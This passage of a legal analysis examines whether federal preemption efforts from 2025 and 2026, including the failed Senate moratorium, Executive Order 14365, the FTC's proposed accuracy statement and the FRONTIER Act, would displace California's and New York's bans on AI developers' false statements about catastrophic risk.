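The developer's reading is stronger. Drafters often add examples for reassurance, which Blackburn had asked for, so courts do not expect every example to change a law's reach. The list supports a looser meaning of "generally applicable", but mainly for laws that single out an industry other than AI. Even the ELVIS Act, the law Blackburn most wanted to save, prohibits copying an artist's voice by any technological means, whereas the false-statement bans apply only to companies that train a certain kind of AI model. A court would have had to go further than the list clearly supports to treat those bans as generally applicable.

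Still, the compromise gave the bans more support than the House text did. A judge who found "generally applicable" ambiguous could have taken the mention of deceptive practices as a reason to rule for the state, particularly in a case about a public safety report that general deception law would cover anyway. This argument would have been weakest for a false summary sent to a state emergency office, because "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" is a consumer protection term.

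Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day, saying its language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" (Axios, 2025). She then sponsored an amendment with Cantwell and Susan Collins of Maine to remove the moratorium altogether, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), a post from the privacy advocacy group EPIC. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, as recorded in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). Hung rightly calls the vote a clear rejection of a decade-long moratorium. But it would give a court little help in interpreting "generally applicable", because senators were voting on whether to have a moratorium at all.

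### The dispute over "generally applicable"

In December 2025, Charlie Bullock of LawAI returned to the phrase "generally applicable" in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*. He wrote that all anyone could say for certain was that a generally applicable law does not single out AI. A court would therefore probably not treat SB 53 as generally applicable, because it imposes requirements specifically on AI companies. He had found some decisions on the phrase in other preemption disputes, but none that did much to clarify what it would mean for AI. He expected extensive litigation and conflicting rulings if Congress enacted an exception for generally applicable laws.

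Bullock was mostly uncertain about other kinds of law, such as statutes like the ELVIS Act, which Tennessee passed because of AI but which is not limited to it, and old statutes that happen to burden AI more than other technologies. Haykel found a similar problem in a Maine law that restricts government use of facial recognition. He thought a court might call it generally applicable because it also covers facial recognition that does not use AI. The false-statement bans apply only to AI companies, since a company must train an AI model to become a frontier developer.

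Opponents and supporters of the moratorium both distinguished preempted laws from permitted ones in ways that would leave the bans preempted. Cantwell argued that decades-old robocall laws would be preempted because they treat telemarketers who use automatic dialling systems differently from those who use people. Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation*, written in support of a moratorium, criticised states for singling out large AI developers for transparency rules, and contrasted this with enforcing existing law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, instead described the moratorium proposals as covering laws whose "primary purpose" is to regulate AI. In the House text, those words appear only in the exception for laws that facilitate AI. But if a court had adopted Cato's test, California could have argued that the primary purpose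 of its ban, taken alone, is to prevent deception.

Other critics doubted that the exception would protect even ordinary laws. The National Consumers League warned that the compromise's exemptions were so vague that it could preempt nearly any rule on automated decision-making, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Tech Policy Press' *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*, an essay on the House version, predicted that states could not enforce any non-criminal law where someone had used a computer. That seems exaggerated, because contract law does not regulate AI models merely because a defendant used one. But the warning had some basis, because the exception joined its conditions with "and".

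The closest comparison among the laws Cantwell expected the compromise to override is another Maine statute, from June 2025. It bars companies from using a chatbot in a way that misleads consumers into thinking they are dealing with a human, unless the company clearly discloses that they are not. The statute is a consumer deception law by ordinary standards, and it protects consumers more directly than the false-statement bans do, but Cantwell's office listed it among laws that directly regulate AI systems. Her office was arguing against the amendment and had reason to make the list long, but the example illustrates that a deceptive-practices label would do little to help a statute written only for AI.

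### Judging the ban apart from SB 53

Bullock was assessing SB 53 as a whole, and he emphasised that it imposes "new requirements". That reason fits the false-statement ban less well than the rest of the act. The duty to publish a framework is new, but the duty not to lie in a public safety report mostly existed already, unlike the duty not to lie in confidential summaries and testimony.

The other half of his reason applies fully. The ban binds only frontier developers, so it singles out AI as clearly as the publishing rules do. A court could conclude otherwise only by defining a general law by what it forbids and ignoring whom it binds. The arbitration cases leave some room for that approach, but only where a special rule repeats what general law already provides. So the ban, judged alone, would still probably not qualify for an exception for generally applicable law, though this is less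 certain than for SB 53 as a whole.

Separating the ban from the rest of each law would have helped the states more in arguing that the moratorium did not cover it at all. Maine's chatbot law governs how companies use AI systems, and SB 53's framework duty governs how developers assess and limit the dangers of their models. The ban on false statements about risk governs only what a developer says. The ban on false statements about compliance with a framework is harder to separate, because a company that may not misreport its compliance has a stronger reason to comply. If the moratorium had become law, California would have done best to sue first over a false statement about risk and argue that it was regulating the statement, not the model.

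## The executive order, the White House framework and the FTC's proposed statement

Supporters of the moratorium tried to put it into a defence spending bill later in 2025 and failed again, as Moriarty recounted in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). On 11 December President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order instructs federal officials but does not itself displace state law, so a developer sued over a false safety statement could not use the order as a defence. The order can affect state laws only if the agencies act on it and an existing federal statute supports their action.

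### The order's task force, evaluation and funding conditions

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The task force can challenge a law on the grounds that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that the attorney general considers it unlawful for another reason.

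Neither named ground looks strong against the false-statement bans. California's ban does not require the statement or the model to have a connection with California, so the task force could argue that the state is policing speech across the country. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork sales even though most of the affected farms were in other states. On the second ground, the closest existing federal rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids companies to deceive consumers. A First Amendment challenge, which the catch-all would allow, is a more serious threat, especially if a state used its ban to punish testimony to legislators.

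Trump also gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws. The evaluation had to identify laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The duties in SB 53 and RAISE to publish frameworks and report to state offices are obvious candidates for the second group, but the bans on false statements are not, because a company can obey them without disclosing anything.

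That difference may not protect the bans from the order's funding conditions, because those conditions apply to whole laws. States with laws that Commerce lists as onerous lose some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. Trump also told agencies to consider making discretionary grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its listed laws while it receives the money. If California made that promise about SB 53, it would stop enforcing both the ban and the disclosure duties, unless it negotiated an exemption. It is unclear whether the Commerce evaluation names SB 53 or RAISE, or whether the task force has sued over either law.

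Once Commerce has identified the onerous laws, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, must consider adopting a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws. Its power to do so is doubtful. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it.

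A valid FCC standard would conflict with SB 53's disclosure duties more readily than with its ban on false statements, since a developer could comply with both the standard and the ban by filing a truthful federal report. Both bans also cover lies to the FCC, but federal law might preempt them there. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal law impliedly preempted state-law claims that a company had deceived the Food and Drug Administration. It reasoned that states have not traditionally policed fraud against federal agencies and that the agency had its own powers to punish it. A federal reporting system could therefore preempt the bans for some lies even without a preemption clause.

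### What the March framework would leave to the states

The order asked two White House advisers to draft a legislative recommendation for Congress and listed the kinds of state law that the recommendation should not propose to preempt. The list covered child safety, data-centre infrastructure, state governments' own use of AI and "other topics as shall be determined". It did not mention fraud or consumer protection.

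The White House added both in its recommendations, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, released on 20 March 2026. According to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, the four-page document asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to let states keep enforcing laws that prohibit fraud or protect children and consumers. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the document also asks Congress to preempt state laws that regulate "AI development", because the White House considers development an interstate matter that affects foreign policy and national security.

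California could argue that its ban fits comfortably within the White House framework. The ban prohibits misleading statements, a familiar form of consumer protection, and it requires so little of an honest developer that the burden is hard to call undue. A developer would reply that defending a claim about the size of a catastrophic risk could mean years of litigation over contested science. It would also argue that at least the part of the ban covering statements about its own safety framework regulates AI development indirectly.

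The exception's scope is harder to determine. Alston & Bird describes it as preserving states' traditional police powers, meaning their long-standing authority to protect the public. If Congress used similar wording, California's Unfair Competition Law would have a much clearer claim to protection than a ban enacted in 2025 for a few companies. California would argue that its traditional power over deception includes choosing which kinds to punish, as it did with false "Made in U.S.A." labels, but that argument is weak for the confidential summaries.

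No court will have to resolve this dispute on the framework's own terms. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight, describe the framework's recommendations as nonbinding. The framework also gives no detail on how to turn its proposals into legislation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026). Those who drafted later bills had to decide whether "consumer protection" meant a subject or a set of general statutes.

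### The FTC's theory of state-mandated deception

Trump also told the FTC to explain when the FTC Act preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. The deadline was 11 March 2026, but the commissioners did not vote until July, when they voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. The comment period closed on 31 July. News coverage describes only the proposal, and it is unclear whether the FTC has since adopted a final version.

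According to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC believes that companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, that their AI systems give the best answers that technology and resources allow. Customers have learned to trust those answers. The FTC cited one developer's finding that, more than 90 per cent of the time, people accept a system's output without checking it. On this view, a company misleads its customers if it secretly trains its model to pursue some other goal. Mistakes caused by a model's technical limits, often called hallucinations, do not count as deception because the company did not choose them.

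The FTC then applied the argument to companies that alter a model to comply with state law. Suppose a state law led a developer to adjust a lending model so that it approved applicants from different groups at similar rates, although the unadjusted model predicted repayment more accurately. On the FTC's theory, the developer would deceive a bank that bought the model expecting its most accurate predictions, and the state law would not excuse the deception. The FTC (2026) concluded in its announcement that federal law overrides such a state law by implication wherever the two conflict. Its example was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, although Colorado had already repealed and replaced the original version in May.

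The last step is the weakest, because the FTC also accepts that a company can avoid deceiving anyone through disclosure. The disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to change what customers expect, and a line buried in the terms of service is not enough, according to Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026). So the lending developer could make the adjustment, tell the bank about it and obey both laws. Complying with both would be impossible only if the state required the adjustment and also forbade the developer to disclose it. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that commented on the proposal, also concluded that state AI laws generally do not make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. Moriarty thought the FTC had not meaningfully argued for implied preemption.

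### Why the theory does not fit the bans

The FTC is concerned that a state may require a company to mislead its customers. The false-statement bans prohibit companies from misleading anyone about catastrophic risk, and they do not govern a model's outputs. If tests show that a new model can help someone plan a cyberattack on a power grid, the developer can obey both the ban and the FTC Act by reporting the result accurately.

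The FTC already brings cases over similar falsehoods. TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, listed several recent cases about exaggerated claims for AI products, including one against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The FTC also warned in its proposal that overstating how rarely a system makes mistakes could be deceptive, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC proposes new policy on AI accuracy* (2026). A developer that advertised that its model refused 99 per cent of requests for help with nerve agents, when its own tests showed 80 per cent, could violate both Section 5 and the risk limb.

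Some safety measures change a model's outputs. For example, a developer may train its model to refuse questions about making a pathogen even though the model could answer them accurately. But Spencer Fane reports that the FTC does not object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, and SB 53 does not require any particular refusal. If the FTC did object to a measure that a company had promised in its framework, the ban on false safety statements would not force the company to keep it. The company could drop the measure and say so truthfully, although it would have to amend its framework or risk breaching the separate duty to follow it.

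Because of the good-faith exemption, a developer that tested a model carefully and wrongly told customers it was safe would probably escape the state bans but not Section 5. The exemption does not conflict with federal law, because it does not require anyone to make such a statement or prevent the FTC from suing over it. The developer could not use the exemption as a defence in a federal case.

In other respects the bans are stricter than Section 5, since they also cover lies told only to officials. A developer might argue that Congress deliberately left such statements unregulated, but Section 5 gives nobody a right to mislead a state office. The tobacco companies' related argument failed in *Altria* because the FTC had no policy for the lawsuit to obstruct. Developers would have a better case if the FTC formally approved a particular way of describing catastrophic risk and a state then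 called that description misleading. Adopting the proposed statement would not amount to such approval, because the statement concerns the accuracy of outputs.

### Whether the FTC can preempt state law

In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC argued that the FTC cannot preempt state AI regulation with a policy statement, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws and Congress has passed no law preempting that regulation. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, likewise argued that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place. EPIC also objected that obeying a state law is not deceptive, because reasonable consumers expect companies to follow the law.

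The attorneys general of California and New York, the only officials who can seek penalties under the bans, joined a comment that the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) submitted for a coalition of states. They noted that the FTC had conceded that the FTC Act "does not expressly preempt state law". They also agreed with the FTC that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements about their models, and that the law can hold companies to them.

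The FTC's best reply to EPIC is that the agency does not need the power to preempt. Congress enacted Section 5, and if a state ordered companies to do what Section 5 forbids, the Constitution would make the federal statute prevail whether or not the FTC had published a statement. On this view, the proposed statement only explains how the agency reads an existing law. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, accepted that such a conflict is possible in theory, although he was sceptical of the whole project. The reply also weakens EPIC's second objection. A bank may expect its supplier to obey the law without knowing that the law has changed the predictions the bank is buying.

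Still, the reply is only an argument the FTC could make in court, and judges need not accept it. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, in the preamble to a regulation, that its approval of drug labels preempted state lawsuits. Jung expected courts to reject the FTC's theory too. He noted that Congress wrote Section 5 in general terms, and that the presumption against preemption, which still applies where there is no express preemption clause, would favor the states. He thought the FTC would have to issue a formal rule, under procedures more demanding than those most agencies follow.

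A court that accepted the FTC's whole theory would still have no reason to strike down the bans, because neither requires a developer to deceive anyone. To stop California or New York from enforcing them, federal officials would need a different constitutional argument or a statute. If that statute had a consumer-protection exception, EPIC's comments could matter. EPIC described state AI laws as generally building on existing consumer-protection and civil-rights law, and it discussed SB 53 among them. But it also noted that SB 53 applies only to frontier developers, which a company challenging the ban would emphasise.

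## The federal bills of 2026 and their exceptions

Members of Congress published three proposals in 2026 that could stop California and New York from enforcing their bans on false safety statements. Senator Blackburn's draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, is the closest in wording to the bans. She wrote it after her 2025 compromise with Cruz collapsed, and it combines preemption of state AI laws with protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The draft would preempt state laws on how developers manage catastrophic risk.

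California's risk limb prohibits false statements about a developer's "management of catastrophic risk", which is nearly the same as Blackburn's wording. A law can mention a subject without regulating it, and California would point out that its ban lets a company manage risk badly as long as it describes what it does truthfully. That argument is stronger when a developer falsely denies that its model could help someone make a nerve agent, because the statement describes the risk itself and may not concern its management. Blackburn's wording would threaten the ban more when a developer invents an outside review, because that statement is directly about how it manages risk.

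### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They described it as the start of a conversation, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to outside audits under federal law. Section 121 would bar states for three years from having laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

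The draft defines development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Making a statement is an act, so a rule about statements could count as regulating development, though it would not in ordinary English. The date of a statement could then matter more than its subject. Suppose a company previews a model in May and falsely says the model cannot plan cyberattacks, releases it in June, and repeats the claim in July. Read literally, section 121 would stop California from punishing the May statement but not the July one.

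California could argue that "acts" means acts of building a model. The Supreme Court sometimes uses the ordinary meaning of a defined word to limit its definition. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), it held that a woman who put irritant chemicals on a rival's doorknob had not used a "chemical weapon", although the statutory definition seemed to cover what she did. A judge could similarly doubt that a press release is "development".

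The definition of deployment would cause the most difficulty for California's confidential summaries of internal use. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) treats a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party, other than for development or assessment. A company that uses a model only in-house therefore never deploys it, so any lie about that model would come before deployment. The same summaries gave the states one of their better arguments against the 2025 moratorium.

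*Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) lists a California law, AB 2013, among those the draft would preempt. AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of their training data but does not control which data they use, so the sponsors apparently understood "regulating the development" broadly enough to cover a law about information. California could argue that the false-statement ban is different because a company can obey it by saying nothing, whereas AB 2013 compels a company to write something.

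The same document lists SB 53 and RAISE separately, among laws that the draft would "federalize". This gives California only a weak argument that its law was meant to survive, because section 121 is itself headed "Federalization of State laws", and Trahan's office said that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce "these standards", meaning the national ones.

The draft's exceptions cover state laws of general applicability and state authority over activities at or after a model's deployment. Trahan's office gave civil rights, workplace, copyright and consumer privacy laws as examples of general law, and said common-law remedies would survive. People who relied on a developer's lie could therefore still sue for common-law fraud. The false-statement bans would not qualify as laws of general applicability.

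The exception for deployment is more useful to the states because, as described, it does not require a law to be general. California could invoke it to enforce a ban written only for AI companies against false statements about a model that customers are already using. The exception could also cover the report that accompanies a release, since that comes "at" deployment. A developer could post the report a day early to avoid this, but a court would probably treat the report and the release as one event.

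Consumer groups and unions criticized the draft, while two technology trade associations supported it. According to Hendrix, the Democratic co-chairs of a House AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Obernolte and Trahan then divided it into smaller bills. As a single bill, the draft could have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety provisions became a separate bill with a new preemption clause.

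### The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. They wanted a uniform national standard to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations", according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and other committees as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

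Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) limits state law on risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but does not preempt all state regulation of AI development. The act defines risk transparency as "disclosure by a developer, to any State, member of the public, or other person" of certain information about catastrophic risk. This information includes the developer's policies and frameworks for managing the risk, its test results, and a model's capabilities where the disclosure relates to assessing or communicating the risk.

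This definition closely matches what the false-statement bans cover. Because it covers disclosures to "any State", it includes the confidential summaries and legislative testimony that general deception law mostly does not cover. The framework limb concerns statements about policies that manage catastrophic risk, and the risk limb mostly concerns statements about capabilities, tests and safeguards. The federal definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as California's. A state would therefore find it hard to argue that its ban deals with a different subject.

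The part of the definition that covers policies has a small gap. It refers to risks from a model's "development, training, evaluation, or release" but omits internal use, which the bill lists separately elsewhere. For example, one provision lets the Secretary of Commerce restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a dangerous model. California could argue that Congress would have mentioned internal use in the definition if it had meant to include it. The ban might therefore still apply if a company falsely claimed that two engineers approve every action its internal model takes. A false claim about that model's capabilities or test results would fall under other parts of the definition.

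Section 9(b) bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on the three subjects. The bill does not define "new" or "substantive obligations", and the states' main arguments depend on those words.

### Whether a duty not to lie is "new"

California's simplest argument is that SB 53 was already in force when Obernolte introduced the bill. If "new" means adopted after the federal law, California could keep enforcing its ban. New York had also enacted its ban by then, although it does not take effect until 2027. Reading "new" this way is consistent with the rest of the clause, because the prohibition on enforcement would still apply to laws that states passed later.

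The sponsors clearly did not intend "new" to mean later in time. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause is "aimed at" closely related state laws on frontier safety, and gives SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as examples. All three had passed their legislatures before July, so that reading would spare the laws the sponsors had named as targets.

A court might not treat the summary as decisive. Many judges give little weight to individual legislators' explanations, because Congress votes on the text. California could also note that a clause aimed at SB 53 need not preempt every part of it. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, for example, but the FRONTIER Act has no section on them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft had one. Section 9 also does not list retaliation against employees among its covered subjects. A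 judge who assessed each duty separately would leave California's whistleblower protection in place and could consider the false-statement ban on its own.

On its own, the ban might not be "new" because businesses already had a duty not to deceive. California would argue that "new" covers added regulatory burdens, such as writing a framework, but not duties that companies already owed. This reading is reasonable, but it would save the ban only where it repeats general deception law, so it would not save the ban as applied to confidential summaries or testimony.

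The developer could also reply that Section 9's exception for general laws would be largely redundant if "new" already excluded every duty that general law imposes. This argument is not conclusive, because exceptions can overlap, as CAN-SPAM's do.

Perhaps the best reading is that "new" means beyond what the federal act requires. The sponsors' summary describes section 9 as matching preemption to the "governance functions" that the act occupies, which suggests a comparison between federal and state duties. Under that reading, a state could enforce its ban where it prohibits the same falsehoods as the federal rule. The Supreme Court allowed a similar result for medical devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), where federal law preempted state requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, but not state claims that matched them. However, Congress wrote that comparison into the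 medical device law, and here a court would have to infer it from the word "new".

### Whether a ban on lying concerns disclosure

California could argue instead that its ban does not concern "disclosure", because a company that invents a test result reveals nothing. *Cipollone* offers some support, since every justice agreed that the 1965 cigarette law, which barred states from requiring statements, did not bar lawsuits over lies.

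But section 9(b) is broader than the 1965 law. It covers obligations "with respect to" disclosure, which include a duty to disclose accurately. Lawyers routinely speak of misleading disclosures, especially in securities law. The bill's structure also favours the developer. The sponsors put their own rule against false statements in the section on transparency and reporting, so they apparently considered truthfulness part of what they wanted to regulate nationally.

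"Substantive" usually distinguishes duties from procedures and remedies, and a prohibition backed by a $1 million penalty is a duty in that sense. A state might still argue that the duty not to lie is not substantive because it does not determine what a company discloses. Section 9(b) is more naturally read as covering the ban, at least where the ban goes beyond the federal rule. The uncertainty about the word "new" gives the states a chance of keeping part of the ban.

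### Exceptions for general law and for deployers

Section 9(c) lists four kinds of state law that the bill does not preempt. Two of them, laws protecting minors and rules on state governments' own use of AI, are irrelevant to the bans. The other two are general laws and laws regulating companies that deploy or use AI.

Laws qualify as general only if they are "generally applicable" and "do not target artificial intelligence developers". The added condition removes most of the doubt about the 2025 wording. A state could no longer argue that its ban is general because lying is wrong in every trade, since the ban targets AI developers by name. The condition might also defeat a redraft that covered dangerous products of every kind, because a developer could cite the redraft's history as evidence that the state was still targeting AI.

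Section 9(c)(2) lets states "regulate the use or deployment of AI systems by deployers or users", including through consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal or privacy law. It does not exempt consumer-protection laws as a class from preemption. A proviso bars states from using this power to impose substantive obligations on developers regarding a model's development, training, evaluation or release.

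Most frontier developers also offer their own models to the public. The bill does not define "deployer", but under its definition of "deploy", a company deploys a model by making it available to others for use, as a developer does when it sells access to a chatbot. The bill's definition of a developer excludes a company that is "solely" a deployer, which implies that one company can be both. California could therefore argue that it may regulate developers as deployers when they sell their own models.

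However, the company would still be a developer. Because of the word "solely", a company with both roles does not escape section 9(b), and the proviso protects it when the state regulates its development, training, evaluation or release of a model. Suppose a company advertises a chatbot to hospitals and falsely claims that outside experts tested it for weapons risks before release. The advertisement is for a deployed product, but the false claim is about evaluation. A judge would apply the proviso if they thought the ban regulated evaluation, but might not if they thought it regulated only advertising.

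California's argument would be stronger if the lie were about how the company operates the live service, such as a false claim that staff monitor customers' conversations for signs of planned cyberattacks. But the state would still have to show that punishing a statement regulates "deployment". It would have almost no argument if the lie were in a confidential summary about an unreleased model, because nobody outside the company uses that model.

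Other critics worried that the clause would displace too much. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned that courts might apply it to state laws on AI risks to patients and consumers, not just catastrophic risks. That concern seems stronger for incident reporting than for transparency, because the bill limits its definition of risk transparency to catastrophic risk, a term it defines, but its definition of incident reporting includes any "material failure of a safety mitigation" without mentioning catastrophe.

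### The bill's own rule against false statements

If section 9 preempted the state bans, the federal rule in section 4(e) would only partly replace them. Under that rule, a frontier developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" any subject that its transparency report must cover. Developers must publish that report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The June draft had a similar rule with a narrower list of subjects.

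| Feature | State false-statement bans | June draft, section 111(d) | FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the statement appears | Anywhere | Transparency report | Transparency report |
| Subject | Catastrophic risk, its management and, for large developers, the framework | Catastrophic risk, its management and the framework | Anything the report must include |
| Must the statement be material? | Yes | No | No |
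| State of mind | No proof of knowledge; good-faith exemption | Knowing, with a good-faith exemption | Knowing, with a good-faith exemption |
| Who faces a penalty | Large frontier developers | Frontier developers, a term that requires over $50 million in revenue | Frontier developers of any size |
| Who may sue | State attorney general | US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |

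The word "knowingly" would make a large difference. If a company's safety team found that a model could help design a pathogen, but an employee denied this in the public report without checking with the team, the company might not have known that the denial was false. The state bans could still apply, because a careful company would have asked first. The federal rule probably would not apply, unless a court attributed the team's knowledge to the company. The good-faith exemption adds little here, since a company rarely acts in good faith when it makes a statement it knows to be false.

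Section 4(e)'s limit to transparency reports matters even more, because a lie in a blog post, an interview, testimony to a state legislature or the framework itself would not violate the section. The bill separately penalises false information in registration statements and material misrepresentations in the reports that very large developers file after an outside assessment. It has no specific rule for false statements in the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers would send to the Commerce Department, though a deliberate lie in one could still be a federal crime.

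In some respects the federal rule is stricter than the state bans. It does not require a falsehood to be material, and it covers subjects unrelated to catastrophe, such as the languages a model supports. It also exposes smaller frontier developers to penalties, which neither state ban does. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. If a court treated a false report as a continuing violation while it stayed online, 30 days could lead to penalties of up to $30 million.

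State attorneys general could sue under the federal rule if they opted in to the bill's system for sharing reports. The system would also give them the confidential risk summaries and incident reports that developers send to the federal government. So even if California lost its own ban, it could still sue under federal law over a knowing lie in a transparency report.

A state using that power would have to notify the US attorney general, normally before suing, and the federal government could intervene. If the federal government had already sued over the same violation, the state could not sue while that case continued. If the federal government sued later, the court would pause the state's case. Trump told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws, so states might doubt that the Justice Department would share their priorities.

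California could lose the power to enforce its ban before it gained the power to enforce section 4(e). States would opt in under regulations that the Commerce Department "may" issue, and the bill sets no deadline for them, although it sets 180-day deadlines for several other rules. Section 9 has no delayed start, and ARI objected that its preemption of state law would begin immediately. ARI also noted that the July bill dropped the June draft's three-year limit on preemption.

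Even if a court decided that section 9(b) did not reach the state bans, a developer could still argue conflict preemption, on the ground that Congress chose to punish only knowing falsehoods and a stricter state rule interferes with that choice. The exceptions in section 9(c) would not fully answer this argument, because they provide only that "nothing in this section" affects the listed state powers and do not limit the effect of section 4. The state would reply that a truthful company can obey both rules and that section 4(e) does not permit carelessness.

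### Trahan's proposal for a federal floor

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would turn section 9(b) into floor preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State laws more protective than the federal act would survive. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so the details could change.

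If the federal act set only a floor, the bans would no longer need to qualify as general law. The test would be how their protection compares with the federal act's, and they compare well with section 4(e) as introduced in July. They cover careless falsehoods as well as deliberate ones, and they apply wherever a developer speaks. The confidential summaries and legislative testimony are the states' weakest cases under most exceptions for general law, but they would be the strongest here because section 4(e) covers neither.

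The bans are not more protective in every respect. They cover only material statements, impose no penalty on smaller frontier developers, and do not apply to false claims about a model's supported languages. A federal floor would normally fill these gaps, since the federal rule would apply alongside the state ban. A developer might argue that the gaps make the bans weaker laws, but displacing a ban because it missed some falsehoods would leave the public with less protection than before, which would defeat the purpose of a floor.

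A more serious uncertainty is whether courts would compare individual provisions or entire statutes. The FRONTIER Act includes independent assessments by licensed organisations and emergency powers to suspend a dangerous model, neither of which SB 53 has. If a judge compared the entire laws, SB 53 could look less protective, and its false-statement ban might be preempted along with the rest of the law. The ban would survive if the judge compared it only with section 4(e).

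Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raised the related question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Federal health privacy law preserves state laws that are "more stringent", and federal regulations define that term by comparing a state provision with the matching federal requirement. The same approach would suit the false-statement bans. Leaving "more protective" undefined would probably lead to litigation in each state that had passed a similar law.

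A developer could also argue that a stricter rule on statements does not protect the public, because companies facing penalties for carelessness would publish less about their models and people would know less about the risks. This objection has some merit for voluntary statements, since a company can avoid liability under the ban by not making them. It is weaker for the reports that the federal bill would require anyway, and the good-faith exemption already protects a company that checks its facts with reasonable care.

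Industry groups may resist the change for broader reasons. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wants a single national standard and estimated in 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that was extra tax revenue that its economist attributed to faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. Bans on false statements would add little to the burden of state laws on a truthful company, beyond exposing it to separate investigations into whether a statement was true.

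### Prospects in Congress

According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might advance it without Obernolte, who had not endorsed the changes. Besides the floor, the new version would include broader incident reporting and new rules for AI systems that help build new models.

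The November elections improved the revised version's chances. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Hakeem Jeffries is set to become Speaker in January. A clause like the one in the July bill, which preempts stronger state laws along with weaker ones, would now need Democratic support in both chambers. Some Democrats might support it, since Trahan and two Democratic colleagues sponsored that bill. But Trahan has since moved to supporting a federal floor, which would let states keep stronger laws, and the Senate rejected the 2025 moratorium almost unanimously even when Republicans controlled it.

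A floor would face obstacles too. Most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Trump could veto the bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. A floor would leave in force many of the state laws that the White House wants Congress to displace.

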